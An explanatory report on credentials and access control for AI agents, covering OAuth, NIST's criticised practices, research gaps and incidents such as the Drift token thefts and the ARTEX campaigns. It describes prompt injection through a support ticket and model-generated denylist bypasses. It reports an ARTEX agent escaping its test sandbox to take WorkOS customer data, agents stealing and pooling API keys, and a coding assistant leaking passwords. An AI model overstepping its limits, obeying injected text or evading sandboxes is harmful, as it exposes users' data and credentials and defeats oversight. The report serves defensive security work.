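# Credentials and authority for AI agents: shared security concerns, emerging design principles and unsolved problems

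## What credentials does an AI agent use, and why do ordinary access controls fit it badly?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through tools, such as database queries, commands on a computer or requests to a company's web service. Most useful tools require a login, so whoever deploys an agent must also give it credentials: passwords, keys, tokens and other data that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Credentials give the agent authority, meaning the resources it may reach and the effects it may produce there.

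Access control is the part of computer security that determines who has what authority. Designers of operating systems for shared computers had worked out many of its principles by the mid-1970s, and web engineers later added the protocols that agents now use. Neither group planned for programs that decide what to do next based on text they read.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to read one customer's support ticket, fix the bug it describes in one repository (the store of a program's source code and its history) and reply to the customer. The agent needs some access to the ticket system, the code host and a mail account. How much access it actually gets depends on the kind of credential each system issues.

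### What a credential proves, and who can use it if it leaks

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, added the notion of a principal, the entity to which a system grants authorisations and which can therefore be held accountable. Many credentials serve authentication much better than authorisation, or the reverse. In a ticket system, a credential may prove that a request comes from a particular developer without settling whether she may export the whole customer list. Other credentials grant access but reveal very little about who is holding them, and agents tend to receive this kind.

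A password proves only that whoever typed it knows it. If it leaks, anyone who finds it can do everything the user can do with that login until somebody changes the password, unless a second check stops them.

An API key is a long string that a service issues to a developer so that a program can call the service's API (application programming interface, the set of requests it accepts from other software). *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticizes these keys because they do not prove identity, work for anyone who has them, and usually give access to the whole service rather than part of it. People also leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

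Bearer tokens improve on this a little. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the specification for using such tokens on the web, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. The program puts the token in a header of each request, and the service checks the token without checking who sent it. Unlike many API keys, a bearer token can have an expiry time and a scope, which is a label for the kinds of operation it permits. Someone who steals the token can perform those operations for as long as it remains valid.

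A workload identity, by contrast, is a cryptographic identity for a running program. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software executing for a specific purpose. In SPIFFE, an open framework for workload identity, the program receives a private key and a short-lived certificate, and it authenticates by proving that it holds the key. It does not have to send the key, so an attacker who intercepts the connection gets nothing reusable. Someone who copies the key from the machine can still pose as the program until the certificate expires. SPIFFE also offers a token form, which anyone who intercepts it can replay, and its documentation recommends using certificates wherever possible. Even a certificate does not by itself identify the person the program is working for, only the program.

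### One OAuth exchange, step by step

The usual way to give a program limited access to someone's account is OAuth 2.0, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Its core specification, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), begins by describing the practice OAuth was meant to end, in which users gave their passwords to third-party applications. Each application had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got far more access than it needed, and the user could not limit that access to part of the account or to a period of time. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

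Every item on that list applies to an agent that holds a developer's password. The standard that was supposed to make sharing credentials unnecessary is fourteen years old, but according to NIST, giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common.

OAuth separates four roles. The resource owner is the user, here the developer. The client is the application that requests access. The resource server, here the code host, holds the data. The authorisation server checks the user's identity and issues tokens, and the code host may well run that too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains related login standards, treats an agent that calls outside services as a client like any other.

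1. The coding agent opens the developer's browser at the authorisation server. The request carries the agent's client identifier, which its maker obtained by registering it beforehand, and the scope it wants, perhaps a label such as "repository write".
2. The developer logs in at the authorisation server and approves the request. Her password goes to that server and never reaches the agent.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorisation code.
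4. The agent presents the code directly to the authorisation server, which checks it and returns an access token. It may add a refresh token.
5. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes to the code host. The code host validates the token and either serves the request or, if the scope does not cover it, refuses.
6. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one. The developer does not have to be there.

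In Jones and Hardt's sample response, the access token lasts an hour, but the refresh token has no stated lifetime. The refresh token is less likely to leak because it goes only to the authorisation server, not to the code host. However, an attacker who gets it and can redeem it may keep getting new access tokens.

Twelve years of experience with OAuth, including attacks on it, led to tighter rules. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires a client that cannot keep a long-term secret, such as a program on the user's laptop, to create a new secret for every exchange. The client sends a value computed from the secret at step 1 and reveals the secret at step 4, so a thief who intercepts the code in the browser cannot exchange it for a token. The document also prohibits a variant, which Hardt had allowed for highly trusted applications,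 in which the user types her password into the client and the client exchanges it for a token. It is less strict about permissions. Tokens "should" carry the minimum privilege needed and "should" work at only one resource server, but "should" in these standards allows exceptions.

The developer's only decision, at step 2, is whether to approve a class of operations. The authorisation server defines the scope labels, and Jones and Hardt note that no central registry of them exists. If the code host offers "repository write" and nothing narrower, that is what she approves. The token contains no reference to the ticket or the bug.

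### Two principles and two failures

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection, two of which appear in nearly everything written about agents' access. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Under this principle, an airline reservation clerk can book and cancel for passengers whose names he can supply, but can't see the list of everyone on the flight. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and it also leaves fewer programs to audit after something goes wrong.

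Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A file server breaks this rule if it checks a reader's permission when the reader opens a document, then keeps serving pages after the owner has revoked access. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since a change in authority makes that result wrong. They offered both principles as warnings of possible problems in a design, and did not claim that every system could follow them exactly.

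Even when a system checks every access, authority can still be misused through a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard example, from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A user there named the billing file as the place for a compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The operating system checked the request and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, where it kept usage statistics.

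Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to specify which one a given request relied on. A licence covering only the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but the same trick would still have worked on the statistics.

Prompt injection lets an outsider do this to an agent. The outsider puts text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *What is the confused deputy problem?*, a glossary entry by the security vendor Identra, credits the research firm Invariant Labs with a case from May 2025 in which a malicious bug report on the code host GitHub got an agent to copy data from private repositories into a public one. The attacker needed no credential for the private data, because the agent already had one. An agent may also accept a request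 written in ordinary prose, so an attacker may not have to find a specific input that works, as Hardy's user did when looking for a file name the compiler would accept.

### What changes when a model chooses the steps

Much of existing access control still applies to agents. South judges that OAuth works well when an agent acts while its user is present and stays within one organisation's systems, and NIST describes most of the bad practices around agents as problems that identity managers have fought for decades. Ordinary access controls fit agents badly because they rest on a few assumptions about programs that do not hold for agents.

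An administrator can, in principle, read an ordinary program's code and list every service it will call. No such list exists for an agent before it starts a task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, point out that an agent may discover it needs a resource only after seeing intermediate results. The grant, meaning the part of the user's authority handed over for the task and the conditions attached to it, therefore has to let the agent explore to find out what it needs.

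Choosing an agent's permissions in advance is even harder because two routes to the same goal can require different ones. The coding agent might reproduce the bug on the developer's own machine, or it might upload the customer's error log to an online debugging service. Either could lead to a correct fix, but only the upload discloses the customer's data to another company. "The least privilege necessary for the job" therefore depends on which route the agent picks, and the agent already holds its credentials by then.

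A conventional application also gets its user's intent from clicks and form fields, which South describes as a clear and auditable record. An agent has to extract intent from prose, scanned documents or a forwarded email thread, and the user's instructions reach the model through the same channel as the text it is supposed to work on. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between using text to inform a decision, as when a company directory supplies the customer's address, and using it to authorise an action, which a directory has no authority to do. The model receives both kinds of text in a single sequence. A downstream service then receives a well-formed request with a valid token, but the request doesn't show which sentence prompted it.

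Ordinary access controls also fit agents badly because one agent can use many services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol that connects agents to tools and data sources, makes it easy to attach a ticket system, a code host and a mail account to one agent. South notes that MCP's first design had no authentication. Its developers have since settled on OAuth for the connection between the agent and an MCP server, but as of the October 2025 white paper they had not fully standardised how that server logs in to the service behind it, and much of this login step was custom-built. The larger problem is that each service checks only its own requests. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else. But the ticket system cannot control what happens to a ticket's text once the agent has it, and the mail server cannot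 determine where the text of an outgoing message came from.

An agent may also keep working after the user has left. A long task can continue after its first access token expires, and the convenient solution is to give the agent a refresh token. An agent may also start sub-agents and give them part of the job, and Zhou and Zhang observe that a sub-agent can carry on after the parent has changed its plan. Copies of data remain after access to the original is lost, and a message may still be in a queue after the person who approved it has changed her mind. South adds that chains of agents lack a clear mechanism for attenuation, which means passing on authority that can be narrowed but never widened.

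### What the coding agent ends up holding

For this job, least privilege would limit the agent to reading one ticket, changing one repository and sending one message to one address. A developer in a hurry is likely to use credentials that already exist instead. The following example illustrates such a set-up, though the details vary because services differ in how finely they divide permissions.

| Credential | What the task needs | What it may allow beyond the task |
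|---|---|---|
| API key for the ticket system | Read one ticket | Read every customer's tickets, and perhaps edit or delete them, until someone replaces the key |
| OAuth access and refresh tokens for the code host | Read one repository and submit one change | Read and change every repository the developer can reach, and renew that access after the job is done |
| OAuth token for the mail account | Send one reply | Send anything to anyone in the developer's name, and read her mailbox if the scope includes it |
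| The developer's own account on her laptop | Edit and test files in one folder | Run any command she could run, and read the keys and tokens she keeps on the machine for other services |

The developer's laptop account is easy to overlook because nobody issues it to the agent, which runs as the developer. NIST describes this as a common and convenient arrangement that lets an agent impersonate the user and act with her full access. It also weakens non-repudiation, the ability to show afterwards who took an action, because the records show only the developer's name.

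A stranger wrote the ticket, and it could include a line asking whoever handles it to put the contents of a configuration file in the reply "for diagnosis". Suppose that file holds the company's keys. If the model follows the line, the agent can open the file under the developer's account and email it with her mail token. The laptop and the mail server would both allow this, because the credentials are valid and the operations are permitted, and the logs would record that the developer sent the keys to a customer.

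## Which concerns recur across industry, government and research?

The developer in the example has given her coding agent an API key with access to every ticket, a renewable token with access to every repository, and the use of her own account on the laptop. NIST criticised all of these arrangements in an August 2026 list of five bad practices, which it drew from public comments and talks with people involved in building and deploying agents. Standards groups, industry bodies and academic researchers have raised many of the same concerns, although they disagree about how much of the problem is new.

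### The five practices NIST criticised

The first shared concern is credential sharing, which leaves a service unable to tell whether a person or an agent is responsible for a transaction. A company can register its own agents and give each one an identity, but shops and banks have little control over the agents their customers use and may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using her password. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords until connecting an agent securely is just as easy.

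Static and long-lived credentials are a problem partly because they outlast the agents that use them. Companies often start an agent for one short job, and NIST observes that not all companies realise the agent's credentials should be equally short-lived. Agents also carry their keys across tools and networks, and a key can leak at any of them.

Broad access, the third item, can persist even after a company moves from API keys to OAuth. Many companies assign permissions by job role, and employees tend to collect more of them over the years. An employee may never open most of the systems she is allowed to use, but an agent that tries several routes to a goal is more likely to open them. NIST warns that it could delete an entire dataset or codebase in the process. Narrow permissions don't remove the risk completely, since an agent may find a credential that somebody forgot to delete and use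 it to get further access.

Running agents under local user accounts, as the developer does, makes the other problems harder to fix. The company struggles to keep a central list of these agents, and people who run agents this way tend to store static keys in local files.

Finally, NIST criticizes heavy reliance on human approval. Attackers already exploit careless approval through "MFA bombing", sending one login prompt after another to a user's phone until she accepts. An agent that keeps asking for permission can get its user into the same habit without any attacker. Once she clicks "allow" without reading, the record of her click is poor evidence that she agreed to the action, although companies ask for approval largely to get that evidence. NIST also worries about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. Asking which customer she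 meant is harmless, but the same feature could be used to ask for her password.

### What NIST asked and what came back

The August list followed a concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions, which the public had from 5 February to 2 April to answer. They include how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with the task, and how an agent might prove that it has authority for a specific action.

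Booth and colleagues asked how to determine whether a user is allowed to see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any single record in it. They also asked how to tie an agent's identity to a human's to support "human-in-the-loop" approval. Six months later, NIST was warning companies not to overuse that control.

NIST received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), which reports a conference talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than making a more radical break. Galluzzo said standards are normally much more mature by the time NIST starts this kind of project. The concept paper had limited the project to agents inside companies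 and excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, but NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses too.

The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a published summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use instead of "AI". The comments also shaped the ten design tenets that NIST issued in October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

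### Concerns from identity specialists

The OpenID Foundation raised many of these concerns before NIST did, in an October 2025 white paper. In it, South warned about agents that act indistinguishably from their users, and predicted that users would face thousands of authorisation requests and approve them by reflex. The white paper also covers situations outside NIST's five practices. For example, a team whose members have different permissions may share one agent in a group chat. OAuth was designed around one user's consent, and South knows of no popular protocol for an agent that serves several people at once. An agent that operates a website by clicking through its pages also bypasses the controls that a service applies to API requests, so the scope labels on OAuth tokens don't limit it.

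The OpenID Foundation returned to the subject in March 2026, when it answered a NIST request, separate from the concept paper, for comments on agent security in general. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls credential sharing the most pressing threat to agent systems, ahead of any new technical exploit. Members of the group behind it reported that private equity firms had assistants log in to document and email systems with partners' credentials to examine possible acquisitions, and that insurers had agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Some had seen companies store tokens for agents that lasted four months, whereas the foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes.

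The OpenID Foundation attributes much of this to haste. Identity teams say they get days, not months, to connect an agent to company systems, and the quickest way is to reuse an existing API key. Some companies also have little choice, because in March 2026 most services that sell access to language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required an API key for direct access. A deployer who wanted to avoid such keys had to put another system in between to hold them.

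The foundation is also concerned about chains of agents. A person's assistant may pass a task to a specialised agent, which calls an outside company's agent, which calls a service. The service may have a record of only the last agent, not the person who made the original request. Permissions can also add up along the chain. If one agent can read email and another can move money, an attacker who can impersonate both gains both permissions.

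A working group at the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, had planned to cover AI agents by extending an existing framework for the risks of human credentials, but concluded that agents needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The group's concerns include "orphaned" identities, which remain after a company has retired the agent, and dormant credentials that an attacker could exploit. Another is "identity drift", in which an agent gains new capabilities but keeps its old level of trust and permissions. John Fiske, who chairs the group, considers agents that pose as human users one of the biggest risks.

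### Who raises what

Academic researchers mostly write about mechanisms. Zhou and Zhang sort recent work into four areas: turning a task or a company's rules into a policy, establishing identity and delegation, checking individual actions, and controlling where information goes after an agent reads it. They are especially concerned about whether permission still holds late in a task. For example, an agent that sends a request and gets no reply may try again and carry out the same operation twice. They also argue that evaluations should consider the unauthorised effects an agent's permissions leave possible, as well as what the agent did. The coding agent's set-up would be faulty by that standard even if the agent never opened another customer's ticket.

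In the table, "asks" marks a question that Booth and colleagues put to the public. A dash does not mean that a source rejects the concern.

| Concern | NIST, August 2026 | Booth and colleagues | South | OpenID Foundation, March 2026 | Kantara, via Biometric Update | Zhou and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials, or agents that pass for people | Yes | Asks | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
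| Static or long-lived credentials | Yes | Asks | – | Yes | – | – |
| More access than the task needs | Yes | Asks | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Agents that inherit a local user's access | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Approval requests that users stop reading | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Authority passed along chains of agents | Yes | Asks | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Yes | Asks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
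| Untrusted text that steers an agent | – | Asks | – | Yes | – | Yes |

Access that outlasts its purpose is the only concern in every column, but its meaning varies. Kantara mainly means an account that nobody closed, while Zhou and Zhang mean approvals that a user withdraws in the middle of a task. Prompt injection is missing from NIST's August list, probably because the list covers the actions of people deploying agents, and prompt injection is an attack by someone else.

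### Old problems at greater speed, and some new ones

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, Flanagan (2026) says that much of the discussion about agents "wasn't particularly new". Standards groups have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades, and she expects AI to bring back the problems they never properly solved, at greater speed and scale. All five of NIST's practices address long-standing problems like these. Kantara's orphaned identities are another example, since companies have long had trouble closing the accounts of employees who leave.

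Kantara's decision to write a separate framework seems to suggest the opposite. Kantara argued that agents have no fixed location, can exist for seconds or indefinitely, and are easy to copy in large numbers, often without any standard process for issuing their credentials. These are good reasons not to treat an agent like a person, but most of them also apply to ordinary server programs, which companies have copied and deleted automatically for years. Workload identity exists for such programs. Finding what is new about agents therefore requires comparing them with other software, as Booth and colleagues did when they asked how agents differ from today's systems of small cooperating services.

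One difference is that an agent's identity reveals less about its behaviour. The OpenID Foundation points out that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if their instructions and context differ, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. A service could therefore verify an agent's identity correctly and still trust the agent in a situation nobody had approved it for.

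Delegation predates AI agents, since services have long called one another on a user's behalf. But, as Zhou and Zhang note, programmers fixed those calls in advance, whereas an agent chooses its calls as it works. The confused deputy is also an old problem, and prompt injection is a new way to create one. The shared team agent is harder to classify as old or new. Companies have long used shared accounts, but a shared agent must also decide whose instructions to follow when team members have different permissions.

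### How much the agreement proves

The sources in the table's six columns are not fully independent of one another. The OpenID Foundation's two documents come from the same community group, and the second builds on the first. NIST based its August list partly on voluntary comments, and many of those who comment on agent security work in the identity business. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of replies to NIST's more general request, groups Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation as supporters of unique agent identities, limited permissions and fast revocation. Okta sells identity software. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domains. The OpenID Foundation suggested its own OpenID Federation standard as an example of what NIST should support.

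These sources even use similar vocabulary. NIST wants agents to be "first-class entities", Okta's filing refers to "first-class digital identities", and *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has a section on "agents as first-class identities". This looks more like members of one professional community talking to each other than several groups reaching the same conclusion separately.

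A company's commercial interest matters little for claims about how a credential works, because anyone can check that a bearer token works for whoever presents it. It matters much more for claims about how common a practice is, which are harder to check. NIST gives no figure for how many people share their credentials with agents, and the OpenID Foundation's accounts of private equity firms and insurers are second-hand and do not name the companies.

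Percentages from security vendors' surveys are weak evidence for filling this gap. A vendor chooses the questions and often the sample, may count anything from a chatbot to a fully automated system as an agent, and sells a remedy for whatever problem the survey finds. Even a careful survey would have trouble measuring credential sharing, because when an agent uses an employee's login, the company's logs show only the employee. A security manager who answers the survey therefore has no reliable way to count such agents and is mostly guessing what her colleagues are doing.

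### Research in separate compartments

Researchers can test defences directly, which avoids some of these difficulties. But Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that they work in groups that rarely cite one another. His July 2026 study sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories. One group studies isolation, which limits what part of a computer an agent can affect. Another studies access control, which decides what the agent may do there. A third studies time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws, in which something changes after a program checks that an action is safe but before it acts.

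According to Rashidi, isolation and access-control systems are both tested against attackers but almost never compared on a shared benchmark. A company choosing between a stronger sandbox and narrower permissions would find little research to help it. He also describes a test of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, which list commands an agent may not run. A language model proposed ways around them, and the researchers ran its proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation papers in his collection re-tested its own defence under the same kind of attack.

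Timing flaws show most clearly why this division is a problem. A user might approve an MCP tool that supplies a random fact each day, and the tool might later start copying her files. Security researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack, according to the OpenID Foundation. Rashidi regards such MCP threats and time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws as the same problem, because in both cases the system relies on a check that is no longer valid. Yet separate groups of papers analyse them in different terms. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the result of an earlier check applies to both.

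Two further gaps concern mistakes that involve no attacker. The enforcement systems Rashidi reviewed all rely on the policy being written correctly. One paper also found that agents took harmless actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1%, a problem that none of the access-control papers in his collection addresses. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, already includes a similar risk, "excessive agency", in its list of risks for language-model applications.

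Rashidi's evidence for these missing comparisons is stronger than his evidence that the field is split. He worked alone and put each paper in exactly one category, and eight of his 17 categories contain only one paper, too few to show a separate body of research. He released his classification so that others can dispute it, but the file he describes does not record which papers cite which, so readers cannot use it to check his claim about citations. His categories are also partly a matter of judgment. He puts ceLLMate, which filters a browser agent's web requests, under isolation, and AgentBound, which restricts MCP servers, under access control, but Zhou and Zhang discuss them together as ways to limit what an agent's tools can do.

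## What has gone wrong with agents' credentials so far?

Published incidents fall into three groups. Outsiders have stolen credentials held by agents and other AI applications. Agents, or the people setting them up, have exposed credentials by copying them where others could read them. In a few cases, an agent has used a credential that nobody gave it. Press coverage often fails to distinguish confirmed breaches from laboratory tests, failed attempts and attackers' boasts. It also tends to conflate agents losing credentials with agents stealing them, although the credentials an agent steals may have nothing to do with AI.

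### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, identifies likely customers for businesses. Hundreds of companies had given it OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records and support cases. According to an Okta blog post, attackers stole those tokens in August 2025 and could reach data at more than 700 companies. Okta dates the thefts to 8–17 August, but the Google investigators it quotes say they continued until at least 18 August.

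With the chat agent's bearer tokens, the attackers could send Salesforce valid requests in the name of an application that each customer had approved. They did not have to trick the agent or even talk to it. At Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, the exposed data included support cases and 104 API tokens, so the theft of one credential put many others at risk.

Okta blames the lack of a shared way to withdraw a credential across companies. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't hear about the breach until 23 August. A shared alert would have given Cloudflare three more days to replace its own tokens, but it would not have prevented the copying, which by Okta's dates had ended before Drift revoked the credentials.

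Okta sells products for coordinated revocation, and other missing controls probably mattered more here. Salesforce could have required the program presenting a token to prove it also held a private key, although this would have failed if the thieves had taken the key too. Drift's customers could have denied it access to support cases, since an agent that looks for sales leads has little obvious need for them.

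### ARTEX and the search for leaked keys

In the ARTEX campaigns of autumn 2026, the attackers ran the agents. ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, one agent divides the operator's goal into milestones, and another turns these into short jobs for worker agents. The workers run ordinary security tools and add what they find to a shared map, which leads to new jobs.

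The developer withdrew the program in October after reports of abuse. By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

In one theft that Microsoft described on 5 November, an agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching public code on GitHub. It found a client secret, which is the password a program uses to log in to a service. The agent used it to log in to Microsoft's cloud as a service principal, an account that belongs to an application instead of a person. It then requested data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store keys and passwords. Some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the API, but the agent had corrected them about 28 seconds later, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article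 by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is the time for this one case, not an average. ARTEX's role is also uncertain. GitGuardian treats the theft as an ARTEX attack, but Cybersecurity360 notes that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

The same controls were missing either way. The secret was public and still worked, and its application had permission to read the vault. Somebody had to revoke the secret, because deleting it from the code would still have left it in the GitHub project's earlier versions. Microsoft recommends avoiding such secrets by using managed identities, which let an application log in without its developers storing a credential in the code.

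In another campaign, the attackers sought keys for paid access to AI models. Moses, in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026), describes what Amazon's decoy servers captured between 3 October and 5 November. Some of the decoys were disguised as services for reaching language models, and some ARTEX agents sent them requests containing the agents' working notes.

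The notes describe agents taking API keys from AI applications on the open internet, including LiteLLM, a gateway that connects a company's programs to several model providers. The agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, they then used the pool to pay for the model requests they needed to find more keys.

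Each key let the attackers run models at its owner's expense. A gateway is an attractive target because it can hold many keys, and these were reachable from the internet without enough protection. Still, the notes are the attackers' own records. Amazon warned that some targets named in them may not have been breached, and a language model can record a success that never happened.

One intruder on an Amazon decoy MCP server found a tool that supplied cloud credentials and tested them within ten seconds, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon had only moderate confidence that this intruder was an autonomous agent.

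The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, but Cybernews says the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. It therefore does not independently confirm what Amazon and Microsoft found. The alert mentions the theft of personal data about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, but this may not have involved any agent's credentials.

Press accounts disagree about another of the FBI's examples, an October break-in at ConnectWise Cloud Backup. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says the break-in "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* quotes the FBI as saying "attempted authentication", which means the attackers tried to log in to that many, but not necessarily that they succeeded.

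### How far the stolen credentials reached

A leaked credential can give an intruder more access than its permissions suggest. On 28 November 2025 the cloud security company Sysdig observed an intruder become an administrator of a company's Amazon cloud account in less than ten minutes. The intruder had found valid credentials in a publicly readable storage folder. According to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, the folder also held reference documents for the affected company's AI models.

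Those credentials belonged to a user with limited permissions, but that user could edit a small program in the account. The intruder inserted code that made the program create administrator keys. The intruder then moved through 19 identities and used the company's access to AI models.

Amazon attributed the breach to the public folder, but the permission to edit that program was just as important. Without it, the intruder would have remained an ordinary user, or at least remained one for longer. Sysdig inferred that language models had helped the intruder, partly because the intruder tried account numbers that did not exist.

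In an intrusion into Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, the attacker had broad permissions from the start. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that a group Microsoft calls Storm-3168 used two service principals, neither belonging to an AI agent. One carried out more than 300 searches of the victim's systems over about 15.5 hours. The other attempted more than 150 deletions and credential thefts within 35 minutes, and most of the storage accounts it targeted were lost.

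The second service principal could do this because its roles allowed it to delete storage and read storage keys. Locks that prevent deletion saved some of the data. Microsoft found that a secret for one of the two accounts had appeared in a public GitHub post, but could not confirm that the attacker had got in that way.

No agent lost a credential in this case, but it illustrates the accidental deletion that NIST warned an agent with broad access could cause.

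### Credentials that agents and their users expose

People often expose an agent's credentials before the agent has done anything. An MCP configuration file lists the servers an agent can use, and users often put the key for each server in the same file. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in such files. NHI Management Group presents this figure as its own research, but the report it names is GitGuardian's. The access each secret gave depends on the service it was for. These setups lack a way for the agent to use a service without storing the key in a plain text file.

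GitGuardian also counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than the year before. If the two counts cover the same code and period, MCP files contributed less than 0.1% of these secrets. Most leaked secrets come from ordinary software, though MCP files may still be a growing problem.

Many owners also fail to revoke a secret after it leaks. Of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

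An agent can also expose credentials while doing the job its user gave it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from the security vendor NordLayer. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file and collected variables from the whole computer instead. It repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked passwords for live systems and tokens for human resources software.

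The assistant could expose a password just by reading it. Whatever an agent reads becomes part of the model's input, which usually goes to the company that runs the model and may also end up in a saved transcript. The assistant needed one setting, but it could read everything stored beside it. There was no way to give it only the value it needed, and nothing separated the code review from the passwords for live systems. Warnings from earlier sessions did not help, because the assistant did not retain them.

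NordLayer's case is weaker evidence than a breach that both sides have confirmed. In the headline, the assistant "admits" the leak, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text and can be wrong. A log of the files the assistant opened would be better evidence.

Microsoft found a related weakness in a version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that works automatically on GitHub projects. A filter could remove the project's secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but the agent's tool for reading files did not have the same restriction. An outsider could therefore have written a comment that led the agent to read an API key and perhaps other credentials. Anthropic fixed the problem after Microsoft reported it, and no theft is known to have resulted.

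### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

NIST warned in its August list that an agent may find a credential somebody forgot to delete. GitGuardian tested how easily this happens by hiding nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in old versions and side branches. It then gave the repository to a copy of ARTEX that had no special tool for finding secrets. In some prompts, GitGuardian asked the agent to look for secrets, and in others it asked the agent only to assess the repository's security.

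The agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run in which it investigated. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials, and it recovered one key that had appeared in only one version of the code. The model refused to use any of them, so the test does not show what an agent would do next.

GitGuardian's findings are limited evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. ARTEX exists to find weaknesses, and checking for exposed passwords is a normal part of a security assessment. An agent fixing a bug may have no reason to search old versions of the code for keys. GitGuardian also does not report the total number of runs.

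A real case followed in the autumn, when a security researcher was using ARTEX for a benchmark. The agent got out of its isolated test environment and into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers. It took customer data, which the researcher later deleted. WorkOS confirmed the breach in November, according to Help Net Security.

The credential in the WorkOS case was predictable and meant only for use on developers' own machines. The sales application accepted it over the internet, so anyone who guessed it could get in. WorkOS had also set no limit on how much data a single user could download. Stronger isolation might have kept the agent inside the test, but removing the credential would also have protected WorkOS from anyone else who guessed it.

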